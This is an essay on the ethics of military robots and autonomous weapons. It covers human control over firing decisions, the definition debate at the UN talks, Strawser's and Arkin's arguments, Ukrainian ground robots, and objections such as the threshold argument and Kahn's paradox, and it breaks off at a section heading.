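# Military robots and the ethics of removing humans from the firing decision

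## What it means to remove humans from the firing decision

Military robots are machines that armed forces use for work soldiers would otherwise do, such as carrying supplies, scouting, clearing explosives, guarding borders and attacking the enemy. Operators steer some remotely by radio or satellite. Others navigate for themselves, and a few types can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, cited news accounts that more than 5,000 American robots were in Iraq and Afghanistan and had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. Few people object to sending a robot towards a bomb in a soldier's place. People object when the robot carries a weapon, but they often conflate two changes that armed forces can make separately.

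### Bodies and judgement

Removing humans from the firing decision means taking human judgement out of the choice to use force against a particular target at a particular time. This is different from moving soldiers out of danger, and an army can do either without the other. Talk of "killer robots" tends to treat them as one development because the same drone may do both.

The Predator, an American armed drone, removed its crew from the battlefield but not from the firing decision. The crew could sit in Nevada while the aircraft circled over Afghanistan, so a crash could not kill them. A person still watched the video, picked the target and released the missile, which made the Predator a remotely operated weapon. Lin and colleagues counted it as a robot only because it handled some tasks, such as navigation, on its own. Whole assaults may now work this way. In April 2026 Volodymyr Zelenskyy,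 Ukraine's president, claimed that his forces had taken a Russian position with drones and ground robots and no infantry. Such an attack keeps the attacker's soldiers off the battlefield, but a human could still choose every shot.

A soldier who buries a landmine may have to do so on contested ground, as exposed as any infantryman, but he does not decide whom it kills. The mine explodes when anyone puts enough pressure on it, which may be years later.

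The Phalanx is an automatic, radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on warships to shoot down missiles in the last seconds of their flight. Once the crew switch it to automatic, its computer detects and tracks incoming missiles and fires at them. The sailors remain on board, and they are the people the missile would kill. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that such guns can respond faster than any human. The computer makes the firing decision because of that speed, not to keep the crew at a distance.

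Removing soldiers from the battlefield and removing humans from the firing decision are separate changes, and an argument for one does not by itself justify the other. A government that wants to keep its soldiers safe can largely do so with remotely operated weapons. It needs a further reason to stop the remote operator from choosing the targets, such as enemy jamming that cuts the link, too few operators for the number of drones, or attacks that come too fast for a human to respond. The same distinction applies to objections. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill from complete safety would object to the Predator drone even though it has a human crew.

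### The steps of an attack

When an army sends a drone to attack ammunition trucks on a road through farmland, the attack has six steps. A person or machine must find an object moving on the road, identify it as an ammunition truck rather than a grain lorry, and select it, rather than the truck behind it, as the target. Someone or something must then approve the attack, judging whether it is lawful and worth carrying out now, given who is walking along the roadside. Then the weapon fires, and afterwards someone should assess the damage and decide whether to strike again. Armed forces divide the sequence slightly differently, but these steps show where a human can be removed.

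People who write about such weapons usually describe the human as in, on or out of the loop.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Human or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Human, often with a machine's suggestion | Machine, while a human watches | Machine |
| Choose | Human, or a human confirming a machine's proposal | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Human, for each attack | No separate approval; a human can veto | No separate approval; humans authorised the mission beforehand |
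| Fire | Human, or machine on a human's order | Machine, unless a human stops it | Machine |
| Assess | Human, usually with sensor data | Human and machine | Machine, a human afterwards, or nobody |

The fourth row matters most. If the human does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but a weapon with a human on the loop does. With the human out of the loop, nothing anyone does after activation affects the particular attack.

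The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, has a human in the loop because its crew release each missile. The Patriot, a ground-based battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a human on the loop when its crew set it to automatic, because the computer then fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator intervenes. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, has the human out of the loop. It flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Its users program it before launch and do not approve the radar it hits.

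Even when humans are removed from the firing decision, they still decide whether to launch the weapon, where to send it and what sort of thing it should attack. But the operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in its 2026 account of the international talks.

These labels describe how people use a weapon as much as the weapon itself. If a Patriot crew switches from automatic to semi-automatic mode, the same radar and computer still detect and rank threats, but an operator must now order each engagement, so the human moves from on the loop to in the loop. The human's role can also change by accident. If the supervisor of an automatic weapon loses contact with it, the supervisor can no longer veto its attacks and is out of the loop. An operator who locks a drone onto one truck has chosen the target, even if the drone steers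 itself for the last kilometre, but if the operator sets the drone to attack any truck in a ten-kilometre square, the machine selects the truck. For reasons like these, Horowitz and Kahn treat autonomy as a spectrum that depends partly on technology and partly on how people choose to use it.

Military planners expect movement along that spectrum. The US military's revised targeting doctrine describes humans as initiating actions now, but it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). That change would move the human from in the loop to on it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The two statements are consistent because the AI-initiated systems are in the future and the official did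 not say which of the six steps count as critical.

Some machines that are not weapons take over early steps in the firing decision. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between deciding to begin a military operation, picking targets during it, and using a particular weapon against a target. Some armed forces use AI software in the second stage to identify and recommend targets, and humans then decide whether to pass them to weapon operators. This software is not an autonomous weapon by any usual definition, but it may have found and identified the targets, and done most of the choosing among them, before a human looks at the result.

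### The rules that govern an attack

The moral tradition called just war theory separates the question of whether to fight from the question of how to fight. Its best-known requirement for going to war is just cause, meaning that a state needs a sufficient reason. The standard example is defence against attack. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers how wars are fought and binds both sides, including the side whose cause is just.

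Three of its rules recur throughout the debate on robots. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, so they may hit an ammunition truck but not a grain truck. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. If thirty farm workers are resting beside the ammunition truck, and it carries a few crates of rifle rounds, the attack is probably unlawful even though the truck is a legitimate target. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as waiting until the truck has passed the workers or using a smaller warhead. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not what they thought.

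Distinction applies mainly to identifying targets, which sensors may be able to do in favourable conditions. An emitting military radar, for example, is hard to mistake for a tractor. Proportionality applies when an attack is approved, and it is harder to automate because it requires weighing lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. Precautions apply throughout the attack. A commander who launches a weapon that no one will supervise has to make all three judgements beforehand, about circumstances that nobody has yet seen.

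The duties still belong to the commander. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a working draft by the group of government experts who discuss these weapons under a United Nations convention. It provides that humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, which plainly implies that it does not bind machines. In that sense, the people who use a weapon can break the law, but the weapon itself cannot.

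### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose a soldier lays a landmine on an officer's orders, and twenty years later it kills a farmer. The mine is causally responsible because it brought about the death, but nobody blames it. Agents are morally responsible when they deserve blame, which requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have acted otherwise. The soldier, the officer and the government that never cleared the field might all be morally responsible.

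Legal responsibility depends on the consequences the law attaches to people's conduct. A court might convict the officer of a crime or order the state to pay compensation. If no rule prohibited the mine when the soldier laid it, a court may be unable to punish anyone for a death, even though several people deserve blame for it. A state may also have to pay for an accident in which no individual was at fault.

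When an autonomous weapon kills someone, it is often easy to trace the cause but harder to assign responsibility. The experts' draft declared that states and individuals remain responsible at all times because no one can transfer responsibility to a machine. This is clear enough about who has legal obligations, but it does not show that some person will always meet the conditions for blame or a criminal conviction. The weapon may kill the wrong people even if the programmer was careful and the commander was reasonably confident. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine has caused a wrong and no one can fairly be held responsible for it.

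### Why states disagree over the definition

In most of the debate, "autonomous weapon" means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's directive on the subject defines the term in nearly the same words and expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so a Patriot missile system in automatic mode qualifies. Read literally, the definition can also include landmines.

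Other definitions are far narrower. France has reserved the term for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation, particularly the rules on which targets to engage. Few if any weapons now in service would fit that definition. The British defence ministry has described an autonomous system as one that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. The scholars Peter Asaro and Mark Gubrud define the term more broadly, to include any weapon that can release lethal force without a human supervisor operating it, making the decision or confirming it.

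Autonomy comes in degrees, so any dividing line will look arbitrary to someone. Horowitz and Kahn complain that people use the same words for a cruise missile that can fly without satellite navigation and for a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They trace part of the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to a difference in terminology, since Anthropic referred to "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon to "autonomous weapon systems".

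States also have an interest in the definition, because a treaty might restrict whatever falls inside it. A navy that depends on automatic guns, for example, has a reason to want them left out. This helps to explain why diplomats in Geneva have argued over single verbs. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (2025), from a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded a dispute over whether the experts' text should cover weapons that "select and engage" a target or should add "identify". If a weapon must perform every listed function unaided to count, adding "identify" might exclude a system that receives targets already identified by a human. The December 2025 draft included "identify", but it also provided that a weapon does not fall outside the description merely because a human has set the parameters of its targets.

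In September 2026 the group agreed on a description, which it called a characterization rather than a definition. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target with force without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the group adopted it that the test was what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The chair also distinguished a class of targets, within which the system itself selects what to attack, from a specific set of targets chosen by the attackers, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon still fits the description when the class is set in advance.

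A capability test helps anyone drafting rules because a state cannot escape it by announcing that a weapon's main purpose is defence. It suits the Patriot less well because the crew can put a human back in the loop by changing a setting. For judging an actual attack, the decisions that users left to the weapon matter more than its capabilities.

People can ask whether these changes are right before states settle the definition. Does having fewer humans in battle make war less destructive, or does it make war easier to start and harder to restrain? Who can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death when no human chose the victim? Hospitals and care homes already let machines make some decisions about vulnerable people. Do the reasons for doing so also apply to a decision to kill?

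## The case for sparing soldiers and letting machines fire

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that armed forces have a duty to keep soldiers out of danger when a machine can do the job as well. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Only Arkin's argument is about who or what should choose the target, but defenders of military robots often treat the two as one. Strawser favours armed drones but opposes fully autonomous weapons.

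### The duty to avoid unnecessary risk

Strawser set out his "principle of unnecessary risk" in "Moral Predators", a 2010 journal article, and Olsthoorn (2022) quotes it in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. The one exception is a risk that helps achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could.

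The principle applies only under certain conditions. The goal has to be good, so a general fighting a war of conquest cannot appeal to it. The safer means also has to work. When Strawser applies the principle to drones, he requires the military to switch only where it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". A commander may not protect a soldier by doing an injustice to someone else. And because the duty holds only "other things being equal", a strong enough opposing reason can override it.

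Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, remarks that a police department would be wrong to send a person to defuse a bomb when it could send a robot. Suppose a bomb lies beside a school, and an officer can send either a technician in a padded suit or a robot. If the robot defuses bombs as reliably as the technician, the officer should send it, however brave the technician is, because sending him would risk his life for no benefit.

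If the bomb is in a drain too narrow for the robot's arm, the robot can only blow it up where it lies, which would bring down a classroom wall on the children behind it. By taking the risk himself, the technician can protect the children in a way the robot cannot, so the officer may be right to send him.

Jenkins applies the same reasoning to drones. An attacker with a justified goal must minimise the risk to its soldiers unless that would sacrifice something of greater value. Sending a drone usually reduces the risk and usually sacrifices nothing of greater value, so it is sometimes obligatory. Jenkins regards the claim about greater value as the controversial one, and most of Strawser's critics attack it, for instance by arguing that drones make wars easier to start.

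A person steers the robot in the bomb example, and Strawser meant his principle to cover little beyond that kind of control. According to *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), on the anonymous blog The Other Side of History, he confined his argument to weapons with a human in or on the loop, and he recommended that Western states keep using drones but ban weapons that act with no human in a position to intervene. He conceded that his principle might seem to favour such weapons too, since they also keep soldiers safe, but he judged the objections to them strong enough to override it. His argument does permit a Patriot battery under a watchful crew. Autonomous drones scared him, according to an interview in UConn Today, *Zeroing in on Drones*.

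### What ground robots have spared soldiers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine now provides some data on whether robots reduce soldiers' risk. Russian pilots fly small attack drones over a wide belt behind the front, so ordinary vehicles can no longer carry supplies or wounded men through it as they did earlier in the war. Ukrainian brigades send remotely operated ground robots instead. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, put their usual load at 200 to 300 kilograms.

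Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026, 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August, according to *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026). The October figure was 31,398, more than four times January's, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The number of units using the robots roughly doubled in the first half of the year, from 117 to 230.

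These numbers count trips. The ministry says each one potentially saves lives, but it has not published an estimate of how many soldiers would otherwise have made those journeys or how many of them would have died. Some trips may have happened only because a robot was available. Units also have a reason to log as many missions as they can, because each one earns points that they can spend on drones and other equipment (*UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions*, 2026). Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, provide some check by verifying the missions, according to UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more*.

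Ukrainian military intelligence credited the robots of one special operations unit, Artan, with rescuing 45 troops and moving more than 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026. But London Business News noted in *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) that the unit did not disclose how many vehicles it used or how many journeys they made, so outsiders cannot work out how often the robots failed.

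Robots have carried out far fewer assaults than deliveries, which make up the great majority of their missions. The ministry has published no separate count of assaults. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (2025) dated Ukraine's first confirmed combat mission by a ground robot to December 2024, in the Kharkiv region. In July 2025, Ukrainian forces took Russian prisoners using only drones and ground robots for the first time. Zelenskyy made his claim about a captured position nine months later.

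"So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk," a Ukrainian captain, Oleksandr Yabchanka, told the newspaper in 2025. Each of his robots needs a crew. This is good evidence for Strawser's argument, because the machines take over some of the most dangerous jobs in the army. But they work under remote control, so it isn't evidence about whether a machine should choose whom to shoot.

### Harm to people who kill from a distance

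Drone crews are safe from the enemy, but killing can psychologically injure the person who does it. An older view held that distance protects against this. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated American veterans of Vietnam, wrote of "numbed" warfare, in which the enemy is so far away that he hardly exists for the person bombing him. One drone pilot told the political scientist Peter W. Singer that the job was like a video game.

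Research on drone crews does not support this as a general description. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, studied British Reaper teams and concluded that physical distance does not automatically make crews emotionally detached. Olsthoorn reports Lee's view that the crew of a Tornado, a fast jet, flying low over an enemy might be less emotionally engaged than the Reaper crew watching from another continent. Olsthoorn adds that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. Lee's conclusion is about how crews relate to the people they watch, and does not establish how many crew members fall ill or whether they do so more often than other aircrew.

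Jenkins thinks the harm to drone pilots is "surely" smaller than the harm people on manned missions could suffer. He offers no measurements, but he probably does not need them, since people on manned missions can also be killed. Strawser has pointed to the "weird cognitive dissonance" of fighting a war in the morning and attending a school meeting in the evening. Both men suggest moving crews closer to the fighting if the contrast proves harmful, which would restore some of the physical risk that the drone was meant to remove.

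If watching and choosing cause the distress, moving soldiers farther away will not remove it. The philosopher Erich Riesen uses this point to extend Strawser's principle to autonomous weapons in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). He argues that Strawser was wrong to count only lethal risk, and that states should also spare their soldiers unnecessary psychological risk and unnecessary moral risk, meaning the risk of becoming blameworthy. In his view, an autonomous weapon that obeyed the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled one would reduce all three risks, so states would have strong reason to use it.

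Riesen adds that blame weighs more heavily when one person carries all of it. He would rather have a panel of eleven approve a doubtful strike than have a single commander do so, even if both would reach the same decision. He thinks autonomous weapons spread blame in much the same way, among designers, testers and regulators.

This is a reason to remove soldiers from the firing decision for their own protection, but a weak one. Riesen himself calls it a hunch that shared responsibility protects people from trauma. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon and later sees footage of dead children may not feel much better for having left the choice to software. An operator's dread of killing the wrong person is also one reason he double-checks the target, so sparing him that dread is a benefit only if the machine checks as carefully as he would have.

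### Why a machine might hold its fire

Arkin believes a robot could look more carefully than a soldier before firing. When a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, a soldier has perhaps two seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened father. If he waits and the driver is a bomber, he dies. A robot in his place can let the car come closer. Losing it costs money rather than a life, so its commander can order it to hold fire until it has better evidence than any soldier could safely wait for. It also would not shoot to avenge a friend killed the week before, as a soldier might.

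Riesen argues that when the attacker's own life is not at risk, it is reasonable to demand more certainty about who is a combatant and to tolerate less harm to bystanders. He also cites the engineer John Canning, who hoped for a machine that would target weapons instead of the people holding them. A villager who keeps a rifle for protection might then lose the rifle but survive.

Arkin wrote, in a passage that appears in lecture slides from Tufts University, that he did not believe an unmanned system could be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". He argues only that one could behave more ethically than human soldiers. The publisher Routledge, in its summary of his 2009 book, described the first steps towards this as "within reach in the future". How often soldiers break the law and how accurately machines identify targets are empirical questions.

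Part of the argument, though, applies equally to a remotely operated robot. An operator far from the checkpoint can wait for the car as long as software can, because his life is not at risk either. Olsthoorn suggests that drone pilots may also be less prone to frustration, peer pressure and the wish for revenge than troops on the ground. Arkin therefore has to compare the machine with a calm operator watching the same video, rather than with a terrified nineteen-year-old. The machine's advantage is then only whatever it gains from applying the rules every time, without an operator's fatigue or excuses.

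### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues tried to build that consistency into a prototype they called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The software sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It operates only after people have authorised lethal force and someone has accepted responsibility for it. They ran it in a simulator, with made-up values for the weapons and acceptable harm.

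In one test, a simulated drone finds a convoy of two to four enemy vehicles with a hospital to its west, a block of flats to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. Its planners have rated the military necessity of destroying such a convoy at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The drone's control software proposes to attack, and the governor then works through these checks:

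1. It compares the certainty of the identification with a threshold that the planners set before the mission. If they demanded, say, 90 per cent and the sensors report 95, the check continues. At 80 the drone may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
2. It goes through the prohibitions that come from the law of war and from the orders for this mission, such as those against striking hospitals, cultural property or anything outside the permitted zone. A single breach blocks the attack. In a companion test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The convoy passes.
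3. It looks for an obligation. The absence of a prohibition is not enough, because some rule in the orders must also require the attack. Here the orders require the drone to engage enemy convoys. Without such a rule it would fly on.
4. It tests proportionality, starting with the weapon most likely to succeed. The designers gave the bomb a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and the Hellfire 20 per cent. The governor tries different release points for the bomb, rejects those that would damage the hospital or the flats, and picks the remaining one with the lowest expected casualties.
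5. It compares the expected harm with a table. A necessity of 2 allows low collateral damage but not medium, which requires at least a 3; high damage requires a 5. The best release point spares both buildings but may kill people in the taxi. The governor treats this as low.
6. It permits the release. If the harm had been too high, it would have tried the weaker weapons in turn. Had they all failed, it would have blocked the attack and reported the reason.

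In the taxi example, people, not the software, decided that a few lorries were worth a driver's life. They did so when they filled in the table and rated the convoy a 2, before anyone knew that there would be a taxi. If they had rated it a 1, the drone would not have fired. The governor's decisions are therefore only as good as the human judgement it applies.

The damage estimates matter as much. For the bomb, the designers assumed structural damage within 500 feet and possible civilian casualties within 2,000. In this model, a block of flats 1,000 feet from the impact would escape structural damage, but people on the pavement outside might be killed. If the designers had assumed shorter distances, the software would approve more attacks, even if it followed its rules faithfully.

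More important, the prototype assumed that targets had been identified accurately, which is the task soldiers find hardest. Its designers called this a major assumption of their work. The governor followed its rules when its information was correct, but a lorry full of refugees would have passed the first check if the sensors had labelled it a military truck with 95 per cent certainty. When the technology writer Paul Hyman asked Arkin whether the Pentagon meant to use the system, Arkin said he did not know.

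A governor, software that blocks unlawful shots, could also restrain a human if it were installed on a remotely operated weapon, and the operator would still choose every target. Arkin hoped that messages to military lawyers would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. Someone convinced by the case for governors could therefore want one on every drone and still want a person to fire.

### Whose life should bear the risk

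The expendability of machines may matter most in a debate that began without robots. After the Gaza war of 2008–2009, Israeli and American thinkers disagreed in the *New York Review of Books* about how much danger soldiers must accept to avoid killing civilians. Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised the Israeli army, and Amos Yadlin, a general, held a position that Episcopal Café's *Civilians and Combatants* traces to a 2005 essay. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, the best-known modern theorist of just war, opposed them.

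Kasher and Yadlin held that "a combatant is a citizen in uniform", a phrase quoted in *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009). They argued that a state owes its conscripts the same protection as other citizens and has no comparable duty to foreign civilians in territory it does not control. In their view, militants who fight from among those civilians bear the blame for the civilians' deaths. Margalit and Walzer called this argument "wrong and dangerous" because it erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants.

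Suppose a gunman is firing from a house where a family of four is hiding. Artillery would kill him and probably the whole family. A squad could enter and spare the family, but with a one in ten risk of losing a soldier. Kasher and Yadlin hold that the army is not obliged to take that risk for the family. Margalit and Walzer would have the commander decide as if the family were his own country's citizens, so if he would send the squad for an Israeli family, he should send it for a Palestinian one. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) named and criticised this rule.

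They pressed the point with an imaginary case in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, seizes an Israeli kibbutz. In their reply to Kasher and Yadlin, they observed that Israel would not control the kibbutz either, since attackers do not control ground they have yet to take, so control could not explain why soldiers should take risks in one place and not the other. They did not claim that states owe foreigners everything they owe citizens, and in answering letters from Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they agreed that the United States has no duty to provide Afghans with health care.

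The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Walzer (2016) read his opponents as requiring "zero" additional risk from soldiers in Gaza, but in the same reply he noted that they wanted Israel to warn civilians of attacks even at some military disadvantage. Walzer does not ask soldiers to accept unlimited danger.

The two sides can agree on sending a robot through the door, because it can get close enough to tell the gunman from the children, and nobody dies if he destroys it. NATO faced a trade-off between the safety of its aircrews and that of civilians over Kosovo in 1999, when its campaign killed about 500 civilians and ended without any NATO deaths. The military ethicist Martin Cook commented that the bombing would have been more precise from lower altitudes, where the aircrews would have been in greater danger. A drone can fly low and slowly without putting a crew in that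 danger. Olsthoorn concludes that someone who rejects drones because their crews take no risk may end up endangering both soldiers and civilians merely to prove the soldiers' valour.

The robot resolves the dispute only if it can see as well as the squad would have and the commander is willing to lose it. A Ukrainian unit with three robots and wounded men waiting for evacuation has good reason not to risk one on a closer look at a house. The commander could also take the easier course of using the robot to keep the soldiers safe and shelling the house anyway. In practice, that would follow Kasher and Yadlin's position, even if nobody had been persuaded by it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend some autonomous weapons but make the fair redistribution of risk the decisive test, and a robot that saves soldiers by leaving the family in greater danger would probably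 fail it.

### Why not leave the operator in control?

Remote control already provides nearly all the safety that Strawser's principle requires. Riesen raises this objection himself, asking whether anyone can get safer than a crew bombing the enemy from a bunker in Nevada. For such a crew, the principle gives no reason to let the drone pick its own targets.

One reply is that the enemy can jam the radio link. A remotely operated robot that loses contact has to stop, go home or carry on under earlier instructions. If jamming stops an armed robot from firing while it covers soldiers evacuating their wounded, the soldiers are exposed, and remote control fails Strawser's condition that the safer means must work. The choice is then between another soldier with a rifle and a gun that can fire without orders, and Strawser's principle favours the gun unless the objections to autonomous weapons override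 it.

This reply applies only where jamming actually prevents control and the robot's fire protects someone, so it justifies less than its supporters sometimes want. An army can often keep a human in the decision by other means, such as replacing the radio with a fibre-optic cable or having the operator lock the weapon onto a target before the link fails. Jamming blocks the operator's permission to fire, and it also removes a person who might have noticed that the target was a medic.

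Speed is a better reason to let machines fire, but it applies in fewer cases, such as the Phalanx gun. A ship's crew has ten seconds to respond to a missile that appears three kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second. Strawser's principle applies directly to them because their own lives are at stake and the gun destroys only a missile. The operator of a drone that has followed a truck for half an hour may feel hurried, but usually has time to ask who is in the truck.

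Armies also want autonomy because they are short of people. A 2007 US Army call for proposals, reproduced in the Tufts University slides, left the final decision to fire with a human operator but also asked bidders to consider "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention." Ukraine's robots each need a crew, and trained operators are in steady demand. Some crews work along the front line, where they are in far more danger than a pilot in Nevada, so Strawser's principle supports relieving them. But their robots mostly haul ammunition and carry the wounded. A robot that could drive those routes by itself would take its crew out of danger without having to choose whom to kill.

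## The case against war without risk to one's own soldiers

Most critics of armed drones and robots accept that saving soldiers' lives is good, but they worry about the other effects of letting one side fight without losing anyone. Leaders may go to war more readily, killing may lose its usual justification, enemies may look for victims they can still reach, and rulers may no longer depend on soldiers who can refuse an order. The last worry mainly concerns autonomous weapons, but the other three apply even to remotely operated drones.

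### Whether safety makes war easier to start

According to the threshold argument, the risk of losing soldiers restrains governments, so weapons that remove that risk will lead to more wars. Peter W. Singer has warned that a leader with drones can skip "the kind of consensus building that is normally needed before a war". *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) quotes this line as typical of the critics. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps describe the problem as moral hazard, a term from insurance. A government whose mistakes kill only foreigners may choose its wars less carefully, just as a driver may park less carefully if an insurer pays for every dent.

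Political scientists often explain the logic with a bargaining model. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. If fighting would cause each side losses worth 20, the stronger state can expect 40 from a war, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. The weaker state can expect 20, so it will concede up to 80. If robots cut the stronger state's losses to 5, it will no longer settle for less than 55, and the range of deals that both prefer to war shrinks from 40 points to 25. Deals still exist, but a state that misjudges its rival is more likely to miss them. The weaker state might also give way, which would keep the peace on terms that are worse for it.

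Governments sometimes argue that they need less permission to use force when their own soldiers are safe. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that a 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional approval did not apply to its air campaign in Libya, partly because American forces faced little danger. Crewed jets had flown many of the missions, so the argument did not depend on the use of drones.

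Strawser replies that the threshold argument proves too much. Body armour and field hospitals also make war less dangerous for the side that has them, but nobody proposes withholding them to make presidents think harder about going to war. He concedes that drones may make it easier to go to war. *The Morality of Killing* (2012), a blog post, quotes this passage and still treats that effect as the main objection to drones.

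The reply works against anyone who thinks it is wrong in itself to make war less dangerous for one's own soldiers. Keeping soldiers in danger to discourage war would make them hostages for their leaders' good behaviour. But the size of the reduction in risk also matters. Some soldiers still die despite armour, and their leader has to justify those deaths, while a leader who uses drones may have none to justify. A critic can consistently accept armour and reject drones, provided he can show that the extra wars would do more harm than the drones prevent.

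Reducing the risk to soldiers also makes it easier to fight wars that ought to be fought. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that states unwilling to risk their soldiers' lives for foreigners might stop atrocities if they could use drones. The United States stayed out of Rwanda in 1994, six months after eighteen of its soldiers died in a battle in Somalia. Drones might not have helped much in Rwanda, since many of the killers used machetes at roadblocks and in people's homes, and stopping them would have taken troops on the ground.

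Governments that could fight without risking their soldiers might not use that ability for humanitarian missions. When Walsh and Schulzke asked Americans about attacks with four different purposes, humanitarian missions received the least support and counterterrorism the most, whichever weapon was involved. A government that follows public opinion would probably use riskless force to hunt terrorists before using it to protect strangers.

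### Kahn's paradox

Paul Kahn, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks complete safety for one side undermines its soldiers' permission to kill. Soldiers in war may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing to deserve it, including conscripts who would rather be at home. Kahn thinks this is permissible because each side threatens the other, so both act in a kind of self-defence. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), he argues that once only one side faces danger, this justification no longer holds and "warfare must become policing".

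Policing is much more restrictive than war. An army may bomb a barracks full of sleeping recruits, but police may not do the same to sleeping gang members. Police need evidence against the particular person, must arrest him if they can, and may generally shoot only to stop an imminent danger. Kahn also thinks policing requires different institutions to control the decision to use force. The paradox is that every state has good reason to make its soldiers safer, yet a state that succeeded completely would lose the justification for fighting as an army.

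One reply is that people already accept many weapons that keep soldiers out of the enemy's reach. Jenkins quotes Strawser's description of drones as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters away from their enemies. A gunner, for example, may shell infantry who cannot hit him. A possible answer is that the gunner's comrades are still in danger, while Kahn's argument concerns a side with nobody in danger.

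A stronger reply is that killing can be justified by the threat the target poses to other people, even if he poses none to the attacker. A police sniper who is in no danger himself is justified in shooting a hostage-taker because the hostage is in danger. Likewise, a Russian infantryman may be unable to reach the Ukrainian operator whose drone is following him, but he can kill the soldiers in the next trench and help capture the town behind them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan goes further and argues that people are liable to attack because they are responsible for an unjust threat, so it does not matter whether the attacker shares the danger.

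Despite these replies, Kahn's objection seems right in a narrower set of cases. Suppose a drone finds a low-ranking militant in a remote valley who cannot reach the country that sent it and is not preparing to attack anyone else. His membership of an enemy group is a weak reason to kill him, and the police officer's questions about evidence, imminence and arrest seem appropriate. They are much less appropriate on the Ukrainian front, where the two armies' soldiers are within range of each other.

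### Where the danger goes

Removing soldiers from a battlefield may move the danger to other people. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this "risk-transfer militarism". He argues, in Walsh and Schulzke's summary, that advanced armies shift risk from their own troops to civilians, enemy fighters and local allies. Allies bear this risk because drones cannot do everything that infantry do. In Syria, Kurdish-led forces did most of the ground fighting against Islamic State, with support from American aircraft.

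An enemy who cannot hit soldiers at the front may also look for targets elsewhere. A drone pilot who works at a base in Nevada and drives home to a suburb is still a combatant at home. The law of war protects his neighbours and children, but it does not rule out attacking him there. Weaker enemies may abandon the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in 2010, named American drone strikes among his reasons when he pleaded guilty.

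His explanation is poor evidence that the pilots' safety caused the attack, because he would presumably have resented strikes by crewed jets too. Terrorists also attacked American civilians long before the United States had armed drones. To support the risk-transfer argument, critics need to show that enemies turn to civilians because there are no soldiers to attack, not simply because someone is bombing them.

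A commander whose soldiers are safe can take more care to avoid harming civilians near the target, and some evidence suggests the public would support this. In one of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, respondents gave civilian deaths more weight when the attack put no American soldiers at risk. Only casualty records can show whether armies take this extra care.

### Soldiers who refuse orders

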